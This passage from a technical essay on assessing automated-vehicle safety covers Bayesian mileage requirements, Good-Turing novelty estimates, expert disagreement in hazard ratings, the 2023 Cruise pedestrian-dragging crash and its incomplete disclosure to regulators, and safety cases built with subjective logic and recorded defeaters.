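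Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor reuse some of the old evidence. Zhao and colleagues suppose that version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which together with the 90% prior is just enough for 95% confidence. They ask how far version B must drive without a death to support the same claim, and how that distance depends on the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A.

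| Confidence that B is no worse | Death-free miles B must drive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The same numbers apply to a move from city A to city B. A 1% doubt requires 19 million miles of driving, and a 20% doubt makes B harder to approve than A was. In the worst case, the vehicle is almost perfectly safe in A and just over the risk limit in B. More safe driving in A does not rule this out, and beyond a certain point makes it more likely, so B needs even more miles. An assessor with direct evidence about B, such as tests of the vehicle's safety subsystem there, could use a separate prior for B and would often need less driving.

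Salako and Muhammad describe a related proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release a system in stages. A small fleet drives first, and its safe miles support a prediction about safety over the next limited period, which allows a larger fleet. This keeps the early risk low, but it is still unclear how much evidence the miles driven by earlier versions provide about the safety of each new version.

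### Events nobody has seen yet

Even in a familiar city, a fleet keeps meeting things it hasn't met before. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 after working with Alan Turing during the war, estimates how often this will happen. If a log contains N events, and N₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then

probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

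This is because an event taken out of the log would be new compared with the rest only if its kind appears exactly once in the full log. N₁ of the N events meet that condition, so the share that would have been new is N₁ / N.

Suppose a company records the cause of every request for help with something unusual that its cars send to remote staff. After 1,000 requests it has found 300 different causes, such as a fallen tree or a horse in the road, and 120 of them have occurred only once. The chance that the next request has a new cause is about 120 in 1,000, or 12%. If cars send one request every 5,000 miles, the fleet encounters a new cause about every 42,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter nearly a hundred new causes in the first week.

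To turn this into a crash rate, the company would also need the probability that a new kind of event ends in a crash. If that probability were one in 1,000, new kinds of events would cause one crash in about 42 million miles. Past events can suggest a value, but the log contains no examples of the new kinds.

The estimate also depends on how the company sorts the events. The share that counts as new can range from almost none, if "object in the road" is one category, to almost all, if every shape of object has its own. Repeated encounters also distort the estimate. If 20 cars pass the same fallen tree, the log contains 20 requests, and the company may conclude that fallen trees are familiar when its cars have encountered only one. The formula also assumes that the next miles resemble the past ones, so a log from Phoenix is of little use for predicting the first winter in Denver.

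A problem with automated driving can become public without first appearing in crash records. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around construction sites. According to the Arizona report, federal data contained no Waymo incident connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. The 271.3-million-mile comparison couldn't have revealed the problem either, since it covers only surface streets.

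Any developer would list construction sites as a known kind of event, but the arrangement of cones, barriers and temporary lanes varies, so a log that records each layout separately would contain many that occur only once. The Poisson bound is also weak for such a small part of the driving. If a fleet had driven 100,000 miles through construction zones without a crash, the 95% upper bound would be 30 crashes per million miles, about seven times the human rate that IIHS found on ordinary streets. Once Waymo changes the software, those miles count as evidence for the new version only to the extent that an assessor trusts it to be no worse than the old one.

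## What the assessment owes to the judgement of developers and assessors

Assessors must judge for themselves how far to trust a software update, because crash records don't show this. Much of the rest of an assessment also depends on choices that people make before they measure anything, so two competent teams can test the same car and report different risks.

### Choices that the data leave open

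| Choice | Expertise it needs | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards to list | Safety engineering, traffic | Engineers leave out events that seem far-fetched |
| How to divide the operational design domain (ODD) | Traffic, statistics | The classes follow the available weather labels instead of the causes of failure |
| Which cases count as critical | Safety engineering, vehicle dynamics | The perception team doesn't know how hard the planner brakes |
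| Which threshold triggers a fallback | Machine learning, safety engineering | Few people understand both the model's score and the dangers of the fallback |
| Which prior to use | Statistics, safety engineering | A statistician can calculate with a belief but can't justify it |
| When to stop testing | Statistics | Teams stop when the money runs out or the results look good |

The list of hazards matters most, because nobody designs a test for an unlisted hazard. *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, by Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, treats a complete set of top-level safety requirements as the key to making an automated driving system (ADS) safe. Searches and road driving can add hazards to the list, but someone still has to recognise a strange event as a hazard and describe it broadly enough to cover similar events.

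Setting the threshold for a fallback involves a value judgement as well as a technical one. Test data can show how many needless stops each threshold causes and how many dangerous errors it catches, but not how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision. The choice of a prior can matter even more. In the calculation by Zhao and colleagues, it changed the number of death-free miles required by hundreds of millions.

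### Different risks from the same data

Suppose testers record 6,000 encounters with pedestrians, 600 of them in the dark. The car has three critical misses, two of them in the dark. The company plans a service in which 30% of encounters will happen in the dark.

| Division of the ODD | Calculation | Critical misses per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 6,000 | 5 |
| Daylight and dark | 70% × 1/5,400 + 30% × 2/600 | 11 |

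The estimate more than doubles because the test drives included less driving in the dark than the service will. Separating dark from light driving is reasonable because, if darkness made no difference, at least two of the three misses would fall in the dark only about 3% of the time.

A finer division is not always better. If 60 of the encounters in the dark were also in the rain, and the car missed nobody in them, the estimated miss rate for that class is zero, but its 95% upper bound is about 500 per 10,000. A traffic specialist may know that rain at night changes how people cross the road, but a statistician can say that 60 encounters are too few to measure the effect.

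The definition of "critical" can change the result just as much. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 1.41 seconds to avoid a pedestrian. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², because the road is wet or the planner brakes gently, the same formula gives 1.99 seconds. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the detector found the pedestrian once with less than 1.41 seconds left, and six times with between 1.41 and 1.99 seconds left. Assuming 6 m/s², there is one critical miss, and the car meets the earlier target of one per 10,000. Assuming 4 m/s², there are seven, and it fails. The assessor should use the braking that the car actually achieves, which the perception team may never have measured.

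Restarting a test can also make a system look safer than it is. To show that the rate of critical misses is below one in 10,000 encounters, a team needs about 30,000 encounters without a critical miss. Suppose the team changes the software and restarts the count after every miss, but the changes leave the true rate at exactly one in 10,000. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 40%. The log of the successful attempt does not include the failed attempts, so an assessor has to ask how many there were.

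### Expertise spread across several professions

Few people are qualified to make all of these choices. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) describes how the work is divided among stakeholders, based on a research project with four prototype vehicles. Safety engineers may want the car to monitor its probability of missing a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The specialists who built the detector know that the car can't measure this directly, because it has no record of the people it misses. They may offer substitutes, such as disagreement within an ensemble, the time of day, the weather and the car's speed.

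Someone then has to check statistically that these substitutes rise and fall with the real miss rate, but none of the four roles that Schubert and colleagues define is a statistician. The team also reports that communication was a central difficulty throughout the project, and that it was often unclear what information each group needed.

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) describes six earlier workshops that found similar gaps. In them, automotive specialists in Sweden discussed applying ISO 26262 to neural networks and raised questions that the standard didn't answer. Should engineers treat a misclassification like a hardware failure and give it a numerical target? How much testing is needed to cover a network completely? Can engineers use images from a car's camera to train the detector of a truck, whose camera sits higher? The participants usually ended up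 using "robustness" to mean "something you can trust", which nobody can test. ISO/PAS 8800 has since addressed some of these issues.

A more recent interview study, *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026), suggests that teams have trouble keeping written requirements up to date with their models. It draws on interviews with 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025. The practitioners worked for vehicle manufacturers and their suppliers, including Volvo, Scania, Zenseact and Aptiv. They described teams that retrain a model, replace a sensor or add a function, such as predicting a pedestrian's path, before anyone has updated the requirements and pass criteria. Tests of the new behaviour then pile up, and a safety assessment may rely on evidence about an older version. One software engineer added that risk analysis scores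 change with the tools and methods used.

Two of the interviewees judged accuracy in very different ways. A solution architect at Volvo described calculating it for all scenarios and taking the worst. A machine learning engineer at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, said that a decline in one place had to be justified by an improvement elsewhere that might be more important. Here is how an invented update would fare under each approach, if 10% of encounters happen at dusk:

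| | Critical misses per 10,000, old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2 | 1 |
| Dusk | 20 | 25 |
| Weighted average | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The update passes if the team lets the improvement in daylight offset the added risk at dusk, and fails if the team judges it by the worst scenario. Machine learning expertise can't determine which approach is right, because the update moves risk from people who walk in daylight to people who walk at dusk.

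The interviews don't show how often outdated requirements lead to crashes. Saeeda and Abraham also asked specifically about changing requirements, so they were likely to hear a lot about them. Their sample comes largely from the Swedish industry. The same coordination problem probably affects data labelling. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of labelling requirements based on 14 interviews at six companies, had to draw on machine learning specialists, data engineers and testing experts.

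### How far safety experts agree

ISO 26262 converts the grades for a hazard's severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management, or QM. Small disagreements add up quickly:

| Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, possibly fatal | E4, almost every drive | C3, fewer than 90% avoid harm | D |
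| S2, severe | E4 | C3 | C |
| S2 | E3, about monthly | C3 | B |
| S2 | E3 | C2, at least 90% avoid harm | A |

An engineer who chooses the next lower grade on all three scales ends up at level A instead of level D. This affects how thoroughly a company tests. For example, the standard highly recommends tests with deliberately injected faults only at level D.

In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues measured how far specialists agree on these levels. Twelve specialists, including eight who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262, worked in three groups of four. They rated two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, in 25-minute rounds. The researchers mixed the groups before the second and fourth rounds. Before the third, they handed out rules for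 converting speeds, distances and similar quantities into grades for severity and controllability.

| Round | Rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Still no agreement | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought ordinary quality management was enough to deal with a pod driving into a pedestrian, while the other two rated the hazard three levels higher. The rules helped less than the final round suggests. All three groups gave the unnecessary braking an A, but they still disagreed about its severity. Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest grade, but exposure varied more than severity or controllability for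 the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

Much of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions. For instance, the groups imagined different kinds of collision, and the shortened rules didn't specify one. Participants also said they had too little information about the pod, so a development team that knows its vehicle well might agree more. The experiment had only three groups and two hazards, too few to give a general rate of disagreement. Still, its results make a single team's rating hard to accept unless the team states its assumptions, particularly since companies have a financial reason to prefer lower levels, as Khastgir and colleagues point out.

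Quantitative risk analysis in other fields has the same problem. Khastgir and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found significant differences between different teams' results. The review warned that making everyone use one method would bring the results closer together without necessarily making them more accurate.

### Weighting experts by their record

When an assessment needs a probability that nobody has measured, the assessor can at least check how well the experts estimate probabilities. In many fields, researchers have found that experts' 90% ranges are too narrow and miss the true value far more than 10% of the time. Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

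For a driverless car, a question might be how often, in last year's test drives, the lidar missed a pedestrian whom the camera had also missed. For each of 20 such questions, an expert gives three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of lying below the lowest value, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
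|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the lowest and the middle | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Between the middle and the highest | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Above the highest value | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. It is 1 for A and 0.0009 for B, whose ranges missed the truth nine times out of 20. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so an expert can't get a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. Narrow ranges could hardly make up for a calibration score as low as B's.

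Now suppose the assessor asks how often the rest of the system fails to compensate for a critical miss. A says 20% and B says 2%. A simple average gives 11%, while weighting by performance gives almost exactly 20%. Under the earlier assumptions about crashes and injuries, the detector may then have one critical miss in 40,000 encounters instead of one in 22,000. (The full method averages whole probability distributions, but the effect is similar.)

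The method's record comes mostly from other fields, such as nuclear safety and volcanic hazards. Its main weakness for driverless cars is that the questions with known answers concern fairly common events. An expert who can estimate how often lidar fails in drizzle may be no better than anyone else at estimating the rate of crashes that happen once in 100 million miles. Developers may also remember the answers from their own test reports, so the assessor needs some questions from data the developers haven't seen.

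### A hazard after the first impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) later filed two investigation reports with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. They give the following sequence:

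| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off |
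| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent found no broken part and no software fault that could have contributed. The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact occurred. A frontal impact like this one should have triggered an emergency stop, whereas a side impact made the car pull over to the outermost lane. The woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the car kept going.

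The car was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car stopped in its lane blocks traffic. But someone at Cruise had to decide how certain the car must be about where a person is before it moves again. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should at least have waited for remote staff. They connected within about five seconds, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian, so waiting would have caused little delay.

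Koopman also reports that people at Cruise called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The full sequence, in which one car throws a pedestrian into the path of another, is rare. But the hazard that injured her further, a person under the car, can arise after any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. A team that lists "person under the car after an impact" will test it with a dummy, but one that lists only complete accident sequences may reject each as too improbable.

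Experts also disagreed about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman, citing a different part of Exponent's report, writes that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She was then about 6.6 metres ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. With the EU regulation's braking parameters, it would have needed 7.7 metres to stop and would have hit her at about 8 mph. If it had braked at 8 m/s² instead of the regulation's 6 m/s², it would have stopped just in time. Whether the collision was avoidable therefore depends on the assumed braking rate, but prompt braking would have either prevented the impact or made it much milder.

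### What Cruise disclosed

Cruise first classified the crash as minor and raised it to the most serious category about two hours later. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and remote staff had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone at Cruise spoke to the remote staff until weeks later. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues in an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators that day.

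In most of those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video and waited for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly in three meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company did discuss the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. Journalists saw only a shorter video that left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

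Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. It also found signs that two senior employees were relieved when the department failed to notice the dragging. Two of the written crash reports that NHTSA required also omitted the dragging. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and its review of earlier filings led it to add missing details to four other crash reports, according to its consent order with NHTSA.

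These omissions also matter for road statistics, because comparisons such as the IIHS study rely partly on companies' own descriptions. A short description of the San Francisco crash would still have added one injury to the count, but readers would have concluded that a human driver caused it and that the Cruise car only failed to stop in time, without learning of a fault that could injure someone else.

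### Inside knowledge and outside independence

Only people with access to the car's internal data could have discovered that the software mistook the collision for a side impact and that the map contained an error. An outside tester using a dummy would have seen the car hit it and drive on. That would have been enough to withhold approval, but not to find the cause or predict which other impacts the software would misclassify. Cruise's engineers had the access they needed, yet the hazard remained in the design until the crash.

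An investigation's funding and scope can limit it even when the investigators are candid. Cruise hired both Quinn Emanuel and Exponent. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and neither firm assessed the company's safety processes as a whole. Koopman, who had no outside funding for his paper, examined the safety engineering, but he had to work from the published reports, parts of which Cruise had blacked out. He advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

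Outside testers also make important choices about the scenarios, the pass rule and which parts of the system to bypass, as the Michigan researchers did when they gave Autoware the true positions of pedestrians. A tester who doesn't think to stage a second movement after an impact will miss the hazard, just as the developer did. It makes sense for the outside assessor to choose some scenarios without telling the developer, and for the developer to hand over the internal data from every failure.

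A second team can also analyse the hazards independently, before it sees the developer's list. Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical for carmakers because of the time and staff it takes. The objection is weaker for a driverless fleet, since the second team repeats only the analysis, not the test driving. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose the developer lists 40 hazards, the second team lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found 75% of the developer's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 67 in total. The two lists together contain 60, so both teams missed about seven. The real number is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

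## Combining the evidence in a safety case

After listing the hazards, developers still have to show which evidence deals with each one and why that evidence is enough to argue that the car is safe. They do this in a safety case, which consists of a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and the assumptions on which the argument depends. A widely quoted definition, cited in *Safe AI* (2022), restricts the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for one city doesn't cover another.

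Teams often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, in which a claim branches into smaller claims until each is supported by a piece of evidence. The diagram makes missing evidence easy to spot, but it doesn't show how much confidence the evidence justifies. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that experts may even have to judge for themselves whether a claim needs all of its branches or only one.

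### A small case for pedestrians

Suppose a developer makes this claim about version 8.2, driving with nobody at the wheel in one named city, at up to 40 mph and in any weather except snow: missed pedestrians lead to at most one serious crash per 100 million miles. The argument multiplies the four rates used earlier to set the detector's target:

1/100 encounters per mile × 1/10,000 critical misses per encounter × 1/20 not compensated × 1/5 with serious injury = 1 per 100 million miles

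Each rate needs its own support, and the track tests support a further claim about braking. The results here are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car has at most one encounter per 100 miles | Road miles with a safety driver: 30,000 encounters in 3.1 million miles |
| The detector has at most one critical miss per 10,000 encounters | Component test: no critical miss in recordings of those 30,000 encounters |
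| The rest of the system compensates for at least 19 in 20 critical misses | Simulation: no collision after 1,920 of 2,000 deliberately inserted misses |
| The car brakes in time once it has detected someone | Track tests: it stopped for a dummy in all 198 runs |
| At most one uncompensated miss in five causes a serious injury | None; an assumption taken from human drivers' crashes |

Confidence in a claim falls when the claim depends on several others being true. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four tested claims, and the doubts are independent, she can be only 81% sure that all four hold. To be 95% sure that all four hold, she needs to be almost 99% sure of each.

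### Doubts about evidence, inference and context

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) sorted doubts about safety cases for machine learning into three categories. They took these categories from a 2011 paper by Hawkins and colleagues on safety arguments in general, and worked out what they mean for learned models.

| Doubt about | Question | In the pedestrian case |
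|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Are the results correct? | The annotators may have overlooked the same half-hidden people as the detector |
| Inference | If the results are correct, does the claim follow? | The simulated misses affect only the camera, but real ones may affect the lidar too |
| Context | Do the stated conditions hold? | The test drives may have avoided the busiest streets and hours |

More testing of the same kind doesn't remove any of these doubts. Another 30,000 encounters with the same labelling mistakes would narrow the statistical interval but leave the mistakes in place. Burton and Herd describe this with a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Statistics can measure the uncertainty at the lower levels, but the higher levels concern whether the evidence is complete and whether anyone understands what causes the failures, and there people have to rely increasingly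 on judgement.

Context is especially hard to specify for a pedestrian detector. Developers use machine learning partly because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, so they can't fully write down the conditions under which the detector is safe either. Burton (2023) calls this the specification paradox in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides. One remedy in the slides is to require the car to detect every obstacle, which avoids having to define a pedestrian, but the car would then brake for more harmless objects. Others include narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) and running tests aimed at specific doubts.

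Burton and Herd concluded that a convincing safety case might be possible if either the environment and task or the model were poorly understood, but was inconceivable with the methods of 2023 if both were. Both seem to be poorly understood in city driving with deep networks. Waymo's low crash rate shows that such a system can perform well on the road, but it doesn't refute the conclusion, because most of that evidence came only after the cars were released.

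Herd has since worked with other colleagues on turning the three kinds of doubt into numbers. In their 2026 method, each piece of evidence, step of inference and assumption gets its own rating in subjective logic, and the software calculates the confidence in the top claim from these ratings.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

In subjective logic, an opinion about a statement consists of belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which add up to 1. As in CUBICS, if r observations support the statement and s count against it, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2).

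The 198 track tests without a failure give a belief of 198/(198 + 2) = 0.99, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 2/(198 + 2) = 0.01. The 2 is the usual prior weight, and a larger value would make uncertainty fall more slowly as tests accumulate.

An ordinary probability can't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. Before any tests, the uncertainty is 1. After ten passes and ten failures, belief and disbelief are each 0.45 and uncertainty is 0.09. Assuming a starting value of 50%, the expected pass rate is 50% in both cases, but the untested car needs tests and the other needs repairs. In the CUBICS study by Herd and colleagues, the detector encountered only one truck on a foggy night and missed it. The raw detection rate was 0%, but the uncertainty was 0.67, so the result was mainly a reason to collect more data.

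The 0.99 measures how strongly the tests support the claim that the car will pass another similar test. It isn't the probability that the failure rate is acceptable. If every failure rate was equally likely before the tests, 198 passes make it 86% probable that the true rate is below one in 100, but only 2% probable that it is below one in 10,000. An assessor who enters 0.99 as the belief in a much stricter claim therefore makes the safety case look far stronger than it is.

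### Discounting tests that may not resemble the road

The 198 runs took place on a dry track with a dummy. If t is the assessor's trust that these runs resemble real road driving, a simple discount multiplies belief and disbelief by t and moves the rest to uncertainty. If t is 0.8, the belief is 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79 and the uncertainty is 0.21.

| Passes | Trust | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
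| 198 | 1.0 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 198 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 198 | 0.8 | 0.792 | 0.208 |
| 1,998 | 0.8 | 0.799 | 0.201 |
| 198 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Running ten times as many tests raises the belief by less than 0.01, while raising the trust from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.10. Comparing the dummy with real pedestrians would therefore be a better use of the next month than repeating the same runs.

The conclusion depends heavily on the trust value, which the tests themselves can't supply. A comparison with road data can help to set it. Otherwise, experts have to estimate it, and their estimates need checking too. Large discounts are sometimes justified. In *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, De Candido (2023) found that differences between two public collections of motorway recordings reduced the accuracy of lane-change prediction models by up to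 70%. Both collections showed ordinary motorway driving, so a test can closely resemble the intended use and still be a poor predictor of performance there.

Herd and colleagues' method for safety arguments applies a similar discount at every step. If belief in the evidence is 0.90 and belief in the step is 0.95, belief in the next claim is 0.86. In their example, even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim was only 0.86 after several steps. With beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in three pieces of evidence, it was 0.74. They chose the value of 0.95 themselves and used it for every step, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show that the resulting confidence is right.

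### When several sources share one simulator

Combining independent sources of evidence reduces uncertainty. Subjective logic does this with cumulative fusion, which amounts to adding up the observations behind each opinion. Herd and colleagues warn that safety cases often violate this independence assumption, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or model.

The error can be large. For example, a team might run five sets of 198 simulated crossings on one simulator without a failure. The assessor's trust in the simulator is 0.8 because it may render pedestrians too clearly.

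| Order of calculation | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Discount each set, then combine the five | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Combine the five sets, then discount once | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The 0.95 is wrong because it treats the five sets as independent, though they all rely on the same simulator being realistic. If the simulator draws pedestrians too clearly, all five sets are misleading. Averaging fusion, which is meant for dependent sources, would leave the belief at 0.79. Most real sources are only partly dependent, and Herd and colleagues leave a systematic treatment of this for future work. Their method does let the assessor attach a shared assumption to the claim it affects and count it only once.

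The small pedestrian case has the same problem. Its encounter rate and miss rate come from the same 3.1 million miles. If the safety drivers avoided the nightlife district, the car met too few pedestrians and probably too few difficult ones, so both estimates are too low. An assessor can look for such links by listing the drives, labels, simulator and software version used for each piece of evidence. Track tests and simulations also share a weakness if the same engineer chose the scenarios for both.

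### The objection to a single number

In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. They examined 12 proposals, according to Rushby (2017). Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. The same criticism applies to the 2026 method, whose only demonstration is a worked example. Nobody has shown that systems whose safety cases score 0.9 are safe more often than those whose cases score 0.7.

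A score of 0.79 also looks like a measurement, even when its most influential input is a guess of 0.8. The score doesn't show whether the problem is too few tests, unrealistic tests or a known fault.

Supporters of numbers can reply that leaving doubt out of the calculation amounts to treating it as zero. Readers can easily skip a sentence such as "the dummy may not be fully representative", but they are more likely to ask why belief drops from 0.99 to 0.79. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns advanced AI models in general, argues more modestly that numbers can help people compare cases before a decision on deployment, even if they don't give a meaningful absolute probability. It leaves open whether this is worth the effort.

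The comparative use is easier to defend because an assessor can vary each trust value and see which one changes the result most, without having to believe the result itself. A rule such as "release the car if confidence exceeds 0.9" would need evidence that nobody has, and it would give the developer a reason to adjust the trust values until the case passed.

### Recording each doubt and resolving it

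An alternative is to identify and address every specific reason the case might be wrong. These reasons, called defeaters, are central to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. The team records each defeater in the case along with what it did about it, and confidence depends on how many serious defeaters it has eliminated or reduced. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. They separately assess the support for the case, the arguments against it and the remaining doubts, and they have people build counter-cases to reduce confirmation bias.

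Here is how part of the record for the pedestrian case might look:

| Doubt | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The dummy may be easier to detect than a person | Compared the detector's scores for the dummy and for real people at the same distances | Resolved: the dummy was harder to detect |
| Annotators may have missed half-hidden people | Relabelled the recordings with the help of lidar | Confirmed: the detector had two critical misses |
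| Camera and lidar may miss the same person in fog | Checked the recordings and found only 40 encounters in fog | Open: the car doesn't operate in fog for now |

The two critical misses show why this record can be more useful than a score. With no misses in 30,000 encounters, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate was one per 10,000, which just met the target. Two misses raise the bound to 2.1 per 10,000, so the claim fails. If the assessor had turned the detector's test results into an opinion instead, belief would have fallen from 0.99993 to 0.99987, a change few readers would notice.

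Recording doubts has its own weaknesses. A team can list 50 trivial doubts, resolve them all and appear thorough. The list can't contain a doubt that nobody thought of, such as a person trapped under the car after a collision. This approach also often treats a doubt as either defeating a claim or leaving it unchanged, while evidence often just weakens a claim somewhat. It seems best to use statistics where there are data, and a written list of doubts for everything the statistics depend on. An open doubt should lead to a restriction, as with the fog, instead of a small deduction from a score.

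### Which observations count against which assumption

Burton and Herd describe two loops. In the inner loop, developers collect data, train the model, test it and analyse its failures until they have enough evidence for a safety case. The outer loop starts after release. If experience supports the assumptions in the case, the operator may be able to loosen restrictions once the developer has reassessed the case. If experience contradicts the assumptions, the operator may have to restrict the service or withdraw it until there is a new case.

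Combining the evidence works only if the team decides in advance what results would count against each part of the safety case. UL 4600 defines safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the case.

| Observation in service | What it counts against | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Two encounters per 100 miles instead of one | The encounter rate | The tolerated miss rate halves, to one in 20,000 |
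| Camera and lidar often miss the same people | The claim that the system compensates for 19 in 20 misses | The team repeats the simulation with joint misses |
| The car brakes at only 4 m/s² on wet roads | The definition of a critical miss | The team counts the critical misses again |
| A new kind of scooter appears in the city | The description of the ODD | The team tests the detector on scooter riders |

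A single critical miss doesn't refute a claim that allows one per 10,000 encounters. A detector that just meets this target would average one miss in its first 10,000 encounters. It would have five or more only about 0.4% of the time, so five would be a strong reason to reject the claim. The team should still investigate the first miss, because the detector may be unable to recognise a whole class of pedestrians.

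### What a software change invalidates

| Change | Component test | Simulation | Track tests | Encounter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Repeat | Repeat if misses follow a new pattern | Repeat | Keep |
| New planner | Recount critical misses if speeds change | Repeat | Repeat | Check |
| Different camera | Record new data and repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Keep |
| More districts | Add local encounters | Add local streets | Keep if speeds and road layouts are similar | Measure again |

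The developer needs to recheck the encounter rate after changing the planner, because a more assertive car may meet pedestrians in its path more or less often. If the safety case records which version produced each result, the developer can quickly find the results that a change affects. Without that record, it is safest to assume that any change invalidates all of them.

Herd and colleagues distinguish tracing what a change affects from calculating how much confidence remains after it. Both are necessary, because if a detector is replaced and the calculation still includes the old detector's test results, it will give a high confidence score to a detector that nobody has tested.

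### A trial of confidence updates at runtime

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested a way to update a safety case while the car drives. They used a detector for traffic cones at roadworks in the CARLA simulator. Before the trial, it had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They added some uncertainty because the quality of the dataset was itself in doubt. The update then works as follows:

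1. The monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.
2. The ten results form an opinion. Eight good frames and two violations give a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17.
3. The software combines this opinion with the existing opinion about the detector, which reduces uncertainty.
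4. It then applies a penalty, moving belief in the detector to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from the ten frames.

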